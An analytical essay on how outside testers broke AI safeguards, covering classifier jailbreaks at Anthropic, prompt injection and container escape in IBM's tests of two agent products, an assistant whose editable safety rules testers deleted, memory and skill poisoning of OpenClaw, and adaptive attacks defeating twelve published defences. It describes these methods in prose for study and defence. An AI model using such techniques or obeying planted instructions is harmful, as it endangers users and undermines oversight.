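The most interesting response is the change of architecture, which Anthropic says was meant to deal with the whole class of vulnerability. If Anthropic had only trained its classifiers to recognise that one jailbreak, the testers could have come back with a variation on it. The post doesn't describe the new design.

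*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's staff four months later, probably describes what UK AISI and CAISI found. It reports that attackers had beaten the pair of classifiers in two ways. Some scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only to a reader who also had the question. The paper credits Anthropic's own additional testing and doesn't mention UK AISI or CAISI, so the link is a reasonable guess based on how closely the attacks match.

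One of the old classifiers checked everything that went into the system and the other checked everything that came out, but neither had access to both the prompt and the response. Their replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the prompt first, then checks the response in batches as the model writes it, with the prompt still available. This also eases the problem of checking before decoding. Cunningham and colleagues found that scattered requests often became detectable once the model had begun to reassemble them in its response.

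To compare the two designs, red-teamers tried to find universal jailbreaks for eight test questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
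| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack (self-reported) | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

The rate fell by about half, but the new rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If both designs were equally easy to break and each discovery were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new design would still occur about a quarter of the time. Some of the improvement may also come from model size, because the exchange classifier used a larger model to read outputs than the old design did, and cost about 50 per cent more to run. A later design that also reads whole exchanges had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as the exchange classifier. That makes luck a less likely explanation, although the questions and the payments to red-teamers had changed by then.

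The later design was meant to use less compute. A first classifier, which needs little compute, reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10 per cent of traffic, to a better classifier that needs more. This brings back the path problem inside the guard itself, because the second classifier can't catch an attack that the first doesn't pass on. Anthropic's staff dealt with this by setting the first classifier to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data. It is not known how well that setting works on a type of attack missing from the data.

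No one in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper doesn't identify these experts. If most of the paid red-teamers were also outsiders, being outsiders can't explain the difference in results, and skill, tools and effort are more likely reasons.

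Avoiding a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other. This difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

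### Access that attackers don't have

One objection to these tests is that criminals don't get a company's policy documents, a copy of its unreleased safeguards and a promise not to ban their account. OpenAI raises this objection itself, saying that some of the failures would be much harder for malicious users to reach, and that anyone developing a universal jailbreak would probably raise enough flags for OpenAI to notice and ban them.

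This argument is persuasive for attacks on a classifier, which may take thousands of failed attempts, many of which raise a flag. It is much less so for the configuration faults. According to OpenAI, content could pass through them without triggering moderation, so using them wouldn't have raised the flags that a ban depends on. An outsider might need longer to find such a fault, but could then use it with an ordinary account or tell other people about it.

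Saltzer and Schroeder argued more generally in 1975 that a protection mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works, because secrecy is unrealistic for any widely distributed system. It can depend on a password or key, which is easier to keep secret. The layout of a public product's filters is harder to keep secret than a key, since any user can learn something about it by experimenting.

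Deep access also saves time, which testers have less of than attackers do. Anthropic gave the government teams its list of known vulnerabilities, so they could concentrate on likely weak points. It also let them see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could refine attacks that had failed. Attackers don't have this help, but there are many of them, and they can keep trying for as long as the product is available.

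The objection does hold for the numbers from such tests. The hours a team needs with live classifier scores are not an estimate of the hours a criminal would need, and a success rate with one layer switched off is not the success rate against the product. Readers need to know what access the testers used to discover a fault and what access someone would need to exploit it. OpenAI's post gives neither for the individual reports.

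As with CAISI's test, access can't explain what the outside testers added to the company's own work. Neither company's account shows how much of that contribution came from the testers' expertise, the hours they spent, or their distance from the design.

### Testing after 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says in its Frontier AI Trends Report that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though the expert time needed was rising for certain models and categories of request. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. That is progress, but several hours is still a short time for a motivated attacker with the same skills. The same pattern appeared in cybersecurity the next year. Penligent, a security vendor, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that UK AISI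 found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch.

These arrangements are voluntary, so a company can leave a model out. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Neither side has said that the relationship is over, or whether UK AISI will get the model later. Testing after release can still find an unguarded path, which a company can often close quickly by changing the configuration. A fault in the architecture, like the one that led Anthropic to restructure its classifiers, takes longer to repair, and if the model is already released, attackers can exploit the fault in the meantime.

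## Penetration tests of commercial agent products

CAISI and UK AISI test models from a handful of the largest AI developers. Most other companies that want an outsider to attack their agent have to pay for a penetration test, and they rarely publish the report. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) is an unusual public account of two such tests. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025, whose builders keep the code private.

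Neither commercial product had fewer flaws, or even subtler ones, than the open-source agents that most earlier studies had looked at. One might expect otherwise, because companies that sell software have money and reputation at stake and so tend to have stricter coding standards and formal security reviews.

### The GitHub assistant

One product helped developers fix bugs on GitHub, a website where programmers store code in repositories and report problems as "issues". When a repository's owner put a special tag on an issue, the product received the issue's text, all the comments and a copy of the code. One or more agents looked for the faulty code and suggested a fix, and a majority vote or a judging model chose among their answers. If the owner had turned on editing, other agents wrote the code change, which the owner could accept or reject.

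The testers had the product's code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and they attacked a copy that ran separately from the live service. They say this access only saved time, because a determined attacker could have inferred much the same information from outside. The weakest attacker they considered could read a repository and open issues in it, but couldn't change any code.

An attacker could hijack the assistant with an invented error report. When a report didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct, so the attacker could tell it to alter its working copy of the code until the two matched. The real repository didn't change, but the assistant based its proposed fix on the altered copy. Attackers could also hide instructions in parts of an issue that GitHub doesn't display. Because the assistant read the raw text and the owner saw only the displayed page,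 the owner could tag an issue without seeing the attack. Failed attempts produced detailed feedback, and anyone could practise on their own repository first.

The assistant could also run commands in a terminal. Its builders allowed only commands that it had often used in benchmark tests, left out those they considered dangerous, and banned risky options on the rest. But several permitted commands have lesser-known features that can start other programs, so an attacker could write an issue that made the assistant run whatever they chose. The testers used this to connect from the assistant's container (the closed environment in which its code ran) to their own server. From there, they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories using the service, so anyone able to open an issue in one project might have been able to read another project's private code.

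### The agent-building platform

The other product let customers of an AI service design chatbot agents, give them tools from a library, and publish them at a public address. Eykholt and colleagues don't say whether they saw its code. The testers assumed the attacker was a customer with an ordinary account. Customers can obviously build malicious agents, so the testers left that out of scope and tested whether a customer could gain access to the underlying platform.

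Two of the tools ran code on the platform's own machines. One was a Python interpreter. When the testers asked for a program that would give them remote control of the container, the model wrote and ran it, though its output included a warning that the code might be unsafe. The other tool let customers supply their own Python code, and its debugging screen ran that code without involving the model. The model was therefore another misplaced filter, because any safety training it had could not block code run from that screen.

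The container did little to limit the damage. Programs inside it could connect to any outside address and had access to sensitive resources on the host machine. The builders had left security certificates and the addresses of internal services in the container, which could help an intruder reach other systems. Stored data also carried over from one container to the next, so one customer might find files from another's session.

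### What the builders had relied on

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked both development teams what protections they had put in place. The table lists the teams' answers beside the weaknesses. The paper has no severity scores or count of findings, so the middle column gives the consequences.

| Weakness | What an attacker could gain | What the builders relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking through issue text (GitHub assistant) | Misleading or harmful fixes, offered to the owner as genuine | The owner's decision to tag the issue |
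| Incomplete command filter (GitHub assistant) | Any program running on the hosting platform | Lists of permitted and forbidden commands |
| Unrestricted code (agent-building platform) | Any program running in the container | Customers adding safeguards before they put an agent into production |
| Poor isolation (both) | Other users' code or data, and routes further into the infrastructure | Cloud infrastructure that had already hosted ordinary applications |

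The GitHub assistant's team argued that owners who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues point out that hidden text is a problem for this argument. Owners can also consent only to risks to their own repositories, not to other people's code in shared storage.

The platform's builders similarly overlooked that the platform needed protection from its customers. A customer can use safeguards to protect its agent from the people who chat with it, but it can also leave them out, so the platform can't rely on them for protection from the customer.

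Both products were already available to users, so whatever review they had been through had left all of these weaknesses in place. It's unclear how much this counts against formal review. Eykholt and colleagues say the products were held to stricter standards, which they describe as typical of proprietary software, but they don't list the reviews or say whether anyone had examined the command filter or the containers. A competent review that covered only the application's code could have missed the storage problem.

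The answers do help explain why builders miss flaws. The platform's team knew that customers could run their own code, because that was the product, and it had considered the risk and assigned responsibility for it to someone else. This is better evidence that builders judge their own work leniently than anything in the CAISI case. The command list grew out of what a cooperative assistant did on benchmark problems, so it fits a different explanation, that builders test the paths they designed.

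It is unclear how separate the testers were from the products' builders. Their team tests both IBM's products and other companies', and they don't say whether these were IBM's. The tested products do resemble some of IBM's. Hirzel's *IBM AI Agent SWE-1.0* describes a bug-fixing agent that also runs on open-source models and has separate agents for finding faults and editing code. IBM's *Creating a custom tool in Agent Lab* explains how customers of its agent-building service can add tools. Rival products have similar features, so the resemblance isn't proof that IBM built the tested products. If the testers and builders did share an employer, these cases would show the value of a specialist team that had no part in the design, but not of an outside company.

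### Old flaws, new layers

Eykholt and colleagues claim that many vulnerabilities in agents belong to classes that security specialists have known for decades. This is plainly true of the agent-building platform, where the testers hardly needed to hijack anything. A conventional tester who had never heard of prompt injection would have routinely checked the container's network access, leftover secrets and storage.

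The claim fits the GitHub assistant less well. Its command filter and its container had old flaws, but the attacker got in through a false error report that a model treated as real, and no software patch reliably prevents that. "Known class" is also a loose standard, because almost any flaw counts as poor isolation or bad input checking if the category is broad enough. A more useful test is whether a security checklist from before 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would have caught the flaw. Such a checklist would have included a limit on outgoing connections, which would have stopped the testers from connecting either container to their own server.

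Competent developers left such things out because different people usually look after the model, the tool code, the operating system, the container and the cloud network, and an agent touches all of them. The developer of the terminal tool thinks about the commands a helpful assistant would send. The cloud team is used to containers that run programs written by colleagues. In the IBM tests, the monitoring system watched for suspicious traffic from outside addresses, and it raised no alarm because the agent's traffic came from a trusted internal service. These habits were reasonable when the code in the container did a fixed set of things. But an agent writes new code in response to text from strangers, and a developer responsible for one layer may never hear about this change. Eykholt and colleagues compare such an agent to an insider whom an outsider can control.

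*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) goes further, arguing that the weaknesses of deployed agents are behavioural and appear only at runtime, so a reviewer has to find them by talking to the agent. That is true of the assistant's trust in false error reports, but a reviewer who knew the commands well could have found the holes in the filter by reading its list of permitted commands.

Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call, rather than expecting every developer to become a security expert. They also recommend access rules that depend on the current task, for example on who owns the repository, and logs of the agent's reasoning and actions, which developers at the time didn't always keep. The access rules would have addressed the most serious finding on the GitHub assistant, because an agent working on one owner's issue doesn't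 need to open another owner's code.

### Have agents become safer since?

Eykholt and colleagues tried to judge progress by examining the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on its user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. They did not retest the two products from 2025. They say they chose OpenClaw because proprietary agents often borrow from open-source projects, but comparing different products can't show whether any of them improved.

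The testers found more defences than in 2025. OpenClaw had permission lists for people, tools and plugins, containers for running tools, malware scans of add-on skills, and an automatic audit of its settings. The permission rules applied at so many levels that users could easily get them wrong, and the audit couldn't detect a valid rule that didn't match what the user intended. More seriously, the main session ran outside any sandbox by default, with all the user's privileges. In theory, a hijacked OpenClaw could rewrite its own code and switch off its defences.

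In September 2026, OpenClaw's documentation still described the default setup as an assistant for one trusted operator, with sandboxing off and commands running on the host without asking for approval. But even a trustworthy operator receives untrusted email.

Outside researchers meanwhile kept finding familiar flaws. According to The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026), the security company Cyera reported that OpenClaw had accepted a caller's claim to be the owner without checking it. The Hacker News' *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) covers a later set of flaws, including a rule that blocked access to certain private folders but not to the folder containing them. OpenClaw's maintainers have fixed both sets. They said the practical effect of the later flaws depended on a user's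 settings, while the researcher who found them said a WhatsApp message from an outsider could be enough to start an attack.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence about commercial products. It reports tests of coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The attack arrived through comments on GitHub issues, much as in IBM's test. The agents refused a command from an untrusted commenter, a protection that Eykholt and colleagues don't mention in the 2025 assistant. But the protection depended on information about the comment's source, which an attacker could forge. When the researchers disguised the source, all three agents ran the attacker's code on the developer's computer.

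### Guards within the agent's reach

In July 2026 the law firm ZwillGen published an account, later reposted by Mondaq, of testing a consumer assistant. The testers used only the chat window that every customer has. They report gaining full control of the computer running the assistant, largely by asking the assistant to help. When it met a restriction, it tried other routes until one worked. They then found that the assistant's safety rules were in ordinary text files that its own account could edit. After they deleted the rules, the assistant became more willing to help plan attacks.

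The firm's summary describes turning the assistant into a tool for attacking other users, which is somewhat stronger than the details support. The assistant wrote a plan for further attacks, which the testers didn't carry out, and a proof-of-concept email designed to hijack another user's agent.

A guard matters most when the agent has already gone wrong. Suppose hostile emails hijack the office assistant in 5 per cent of attempts, and a separate program that checks its actions misses 10 per cent of the harmful ones. The attacker then succeeds in 0.5 per cent of attempts. If the guard is instead a written rule for the assistant to follow, a hijack that has overridden the user's wishes has probably overridden the rule too, and the rate stays near 5 per cent. If the hijacked assistant can also delete the rule, a single successful attack can remove it from every later session. Rewording the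 rule won't solve this, because the assistant controls the file that contains it.

ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026, revised in August) states that a safety instruction isn't an enforceable boundary if the agent can "read, reinterpret, or modify" it. But a rule can be enforceable even if the agent can read it. If separate code blocks all attachments to outside addresses, the assistant can read the rule and still be unable to break it. This is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that protection shouldn't depend on keeping the design secret. A rule isn't enforceable if it works only when the agent chooses to apply it, and the problem is worse if the agent can change the rule.

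OpenClaw also keeps its rules of behaviour in files that it reads and updates. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, connected it to real email, payment and file systems and tried to make it do 12 harmful things, such as leaking private data or issuing refunds. Without any tampering, the attempts succeeded 24.6 per cent of the time on average across four models. When the researchers planted false content in OpenClaw's memory, rules or skills, the averages were between 64 and 74 per cent.

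They also tested written safety principles as a defence on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that did worst. When the attacker had tampered with the rules, the principles reduced the attack success rate from 85.4 to 49.2 per cent. When the attacker had planted a malicious skill, the rate fell only from 88.5 to 75.4 per cent, because a skill can contain a program that runs without the model reading it.

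Telling the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or rules worked much better against tampering, cutting malicious changes from 87 to 5 per cent. But legitimate changes also fell, from 100 to about 6 per cent, so the agent had mostly stopped updating itself without learning to tell good changes from bad. Some of those updates may only have been waiting for approval, a delay many users would accept. A builder could enforce the same policy outside the model by keeping the files under a separate account and having other code write the approved changes. The owner would still need to see exactly what would change, because hidden text could otherwise defeat the approval step, as it did on GitHub.

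### Two products are not a sample

ZwillGen sells these assessments. It doesn't name the product in its story, so outsiders can't check the story, and the assistant's builder can't dispute it without identifying itself. The August revision replaces the single assistant with patterns across "several tool-enabled systems". The general point about editable rules doesn't depend on the story, but readers can't tell from it how common such rules are.

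IBM's researchers have less obvious reason to exaggerate, but they also chose what to publish. Their team tests products regularly, and a paper about two agents that withstood attack would have been much harder to write. Even if they had picked the two at random, we could infer little about the market from the result. If only 22 per cent of proprietary agents had flaws this serious, two random picks would both have them about 5 per cent of the time. Selection can also hide serious flaws, because clients can keep their most embarrassing reports private.

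The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of 30 agents, found no public information on outside testing for 23 of them and no published internal safety results for 25. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that known security incidents or concerns are public for only five. An agent with no published results may have passed demanding private tests or never had any.

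The IBM tests still refute the idea that formal review reliably removes basic flaws from agents, since one counterexample is enough. But a buyer can't use them to estimate how likely the next product is to have such flaws. Eykholt's team could help, without naming any client, by publishing how many agents it tested in 2025 and how many of those tests found nothing serious.

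## Twelve published defences attacked by other researchers

The IBM penetration tests found failures, but the public account includes no earlier measurements by the builders for comparison. Academic papers on defences usually report how often attacks succeeded, so a second team can attack the same defence and compare the results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, and the new attacks raised most of them above 90 per cent. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller organisations. They presented the work in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

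### Four kinds of defence

Some of the twelve defences target jailbreaks and the others target prompt injection. They work in four ways:

- **Prompting** defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks untrusted content, for example with special delimiters, so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so the model doesn't lose sight of it. RPO searches automatically for wording that makes the model refuse harmful requests.
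- **Training** defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model to resist by training it on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering** defences put a separate classifier before or after the model. Nasr and colleagues tested Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret-knowledge** defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel shows suspicious text to a detecting model and asks it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model fails, the text has probably taken control of it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted instructions.

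The table compares the original tests with the later attacks. The "near zero" entries for Spotlighting, StruQ and PromptGuard come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). The other entries come from Nasr and colleagues.

| Family | Attacks the builders had used | Rate they reported | Rate found later |
|---|---|---|---|
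| Prompting | Fixed attacks (Spotlighting); old and automated jailbreaks (RPO) | Near zero (Spotlighting) | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Attacks generated by simple rules and by optimisation | Near zero (StruQ); 2% (MetaSecAlign) | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Known jailbreaks and injections | Near zero (PromptGuard) | 71% (PIGuard); at least 90% (the others) |
| Secret knowledge | Simple adaptive attacks and one standard optimiser (Data Sentinel); fixed attacks (MELON) | Near zero (Data Sentinel) | Above 80% (Data Sentinel); 95% (MELON) |

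Most of the later rates are the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeded at least once within a set budget. Data Sentinel's rate is how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. The benchmarks also differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences they tested in 2025, with success rates above 50 per cent, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

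### Why old attacks flatter a defence

A fixed test replays a list of attacks that other people wrote before the defence existed. If *s*(*a*) is the chance that attack *a* succeeds against the defended system, the test estimates the average of *s*(*a*) over the list. A determined attacker cares about the highest *s*(*a*) among all the texts anyone could write, which can be close to 1 even when the average over the list is 0. Adding more old attacks makes the average more precise but reveals little about the maximum. Builders also often train or tune the defence on similar attacks, so part of a good score may come only from that overlap.

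An adaptive attack searches for the maximum. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop in which the attacker proposes a text, scores the defended system's response, selects the most promising attempts, and uses them to write the next batch. They automated this loop in three ways:

- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a model practised on the defended system and learned from its scores. It made five attempts per session, with 32 sessions for each test case, and could read the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
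- In the search attack, a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario.
- The gradient attack used the target model's internal calculations to choose words. Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable and used this one only on RPO.

None of these techniques was fundamentally new. Most of the successful texts were also of familiar kinds, such as those that presented the malicious task as a necessary step in the user's task or impersonated the system's own instructions. Prompt Sandwiching does nothing against the first kind, because reminding the model of the user's task doesn't help when the attacker claims to be assisting with it. Such text is also hard for filters to detect because it can look like an ordinary office procedure.

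Automated scores can also mislead attackers. When attacking StruQ, the learning attacker learned to score well by repeating a phrase many times, which was no evidence of whether the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Their results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the test suite CAISI also used, allow a direct comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of legitimate tasks that the Gemini agent completed. The Protect AI figures exclude attacks that the detector makes impossible by redacting the data.

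| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
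| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence. A builder who tested any of these defences on that model with the fixed template would have measured a 0 per cent attack success rate and might have wrongly credited the defence. The search attack hijacked the same undefended model in three-quarters of scenarios.

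The table also shows that some of the defences helped. PIGuard did best on Gemini, though the agent then completed only about half as many legitimate tasks as it did without a defence. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success from 75 to 47 per cent without reducing the number of tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness seems too strong given that result, but they ran the search only once per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs.

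A defence that eventually fails might still be worth having if it makes attacks much harder. In the scenarios where the search attack on Gemini succeeded, it needed a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. That increase would hardly deter someone who has automated the attack. Nasr and colleagues do think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well send old attacks from a list.

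### Human attackers and automated ones

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. The person with the shortest successful attack on a challenge won $200, and the overall winner received $8,000. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text. They beat every challenge, even though the organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell them that some challenges included a defence.

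The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search attack succeeded in 69 per cent. That comparison favours the humans, because it compares a crowd with a single automated run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search attack. An automated attacker was therefore about as good as a strong individual in 2025. Much of the crowd's advantage may have come from its size and variety.

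The contest's 100 per cent figure also doesn't show how often individual attempts failed. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4 per cent with it, so nearly all attempts against MELON failed, but some still succeeded. The rates per submission aren't reliable measures of a defence either, because different people may have attempted the defended and undefended versions of a challenge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was higher with Spotlighting (43.7 per cent) than without it (28.8 per cent), but Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the agent that much easier to hijack.

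### The same pattern in image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Researchers had earlier seen many teams' defences for image classifiers repeatedly broken by others. These defences were meant to stop adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier gives them the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, and Athalye and colleagues broke another group of defences in 2018.

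Builders responded to the criticism by trying adaptive attacks on their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose builders did this rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one, although some kept part of their robustness. They had chosen the thirteen for variety and published all the results, so the total doesn't leave out defences that held.

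The builders of most of these thirteen defences had attacked them with the defence in mind and still missed the weakness, so relying on old attacks was not the only mistake builders made. Two of the cases show how builders can miss a weakness despite such testing.

One defence used a separate detector for each type of object to check whether an image really belonged to the type the classifier had named. Tramèr and colleagues thought its builders had done everything right and at first expected it to hold, but then found a weakness in the builders' own attack. It tried to fool all the detectors at once, which wasted much of the small change it could make to the image, because an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the label the classifier has given. Attacking one detector at a time reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack from 30 to 11 per cent.

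The builders of another defence tested it with an attack that combined four goals in one formula, which made the attack very hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler method and cut accuracy to zero on a standard set of images. They also found that the builders' attack code left out a normal step. The defence used the same code to judge whether an image was suspicious, so leaving out the step probably weakened both the defence and the test. The builders said they had left it out on purpose.

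Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the builders' own, so better technology can't explain the difference. The second case fits the idea that builders carry the assumptions behind their code into their tests. Tramèr and colleagues also report that builders often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. That could reflect inexperience or haste as easily as a blind spot.

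The builders' motives may also have mattered. A builder whose attack on their own defence fails can publish that result, which gives them a reason to stop. The study didn't test this explanation, and Tramèr's team also had exceptional experience in breaking defences.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the builders of all thirteen defences before publishing. Every group acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which didn't respond to the first message. None of the teams behind the twelve language-model defences appears to have published a reply to Nasr and colleagues.

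### How much came from being separate?

Besides being independent of the builders, Nasr and colleagues included experienced attackers, had a lot of computing power, and aimed to break the defences. They did not limit the attacker's budget, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail rather than how many resources it would take to break.

The tests of MELON separate the effect of a long search from the effect of knowing the defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded in 23 per cent of scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 76 per cent without any information about MELON, and in 95 per cent when the attacking model was told how MELON worked. So the search added 53 percentage points and knowledge of the defence added 19. This is one defence on one model, and knowledge might have added more if the search had been shorter. But MELON's builders already had the knowledge,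 and they could have run a search themselves.

The attacking team also wasn't completely separate from the builders. Chawin Sitawarin had co-written StruQ, Sander Schulhoff had written up Prompt Sandwiching, and several of the attackers worked for Google, which sells Model Armor. The team still broke all three defences. This result doesn't show what Sitawarin or Schulhoff would have found alone, because they worked with a dozen colleagues who had no stake in those two defences. Nasr and colleagues advise builders to try to break their own defences by hand, because builders are often in the best position to find the weaknesses.

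Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on skill in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study that includes attacks on the company's own models. Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked in eight pairs, sharing notes and their best attempts. Together they could make up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' external guards, so the results apply only to the models themselves.

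The success of attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, depended heavily on the attacking model. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded within 150 attempts, alongside that attacker's score on ExploitBench, a separate test of hacking ability.

| Attacking model | Success against Gemini 4 Argon | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 24.7% |
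| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.9% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.3% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 87.4% |

Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself more successfully than any of the three models from other developers did. Its success rate rose to 34 per cent with all 320 attempts. The attacker's skill mattered more here than whether it came from a different developer. An equally capable model from another company might have done better, but Kurakin and colleagues didn't test one.

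Taken with the 2020 results, this suggests that builders could find many of these failures themselves if they had strong attackers, enough time and a real desire to break their own defences. Outside attackers may be most useful because they want the attack to succeed. They also make the result more credible, since readers can't easily tell whether a builder's attack failed because the defence was strong or because the attempt was weak.

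### Defences tested adaptively from the start

Some builders now design adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents. Its builders tested it against an attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings and planted two hostile passages to have two chances of getting one through. The attack succeeded 4.76 per cent of the time on one set of documents and 23.20 per cent on another. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), the builders trained a new attacking model for each target. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the worst fixed attack with the worst adaptive one for each defence it covers.

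These tests are much better than replaying a list. But the 4.76 per cent is only the minimum a well-informed attacker could achieve against MINE, and one with a better idea might achieve much more. The builders of the thirteen image defences had also reported their own adaptive tests.

Defences that don't depend on a model's judgement may hold up better. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted content, so the twelve failures are little evidence about defences of this kind. Because planted text can't change a settled plan, the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. But such an agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads.

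Narisetty and colleagues warn that builders have mostly tested these systems on fixed attacks too. The team retested one such system, Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. This broadly confirmed the conclusion of Progent's builders, who had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. The retest was small and used a weak model and a single handwritten attack template, and Narisetty and colleagues don't claim that it settles the question.

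*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is probably unusually well suited to protecting secrets, because its builder knows exactly what it has to look for. It's much harder to write a rule that recognises every harmful email an office assistant might send.

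In *New prompt injection papers*, the programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) doubted that reliable defences would arrive soon. He recommended a rule from Meta that limits what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted content, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The office assistant has all three, so under this rule a person would have to approve its actions.

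Models have become harder to hijack since then, at least on the older tests. In 2025, the search attack succeeded in all 80 AgentDojo scenarios against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of them within about 13 queries. In 2026, Kurakin and colleagues ran the same scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's other guards switched on, and their attacker succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. The comparison is rough because the attackers were different.

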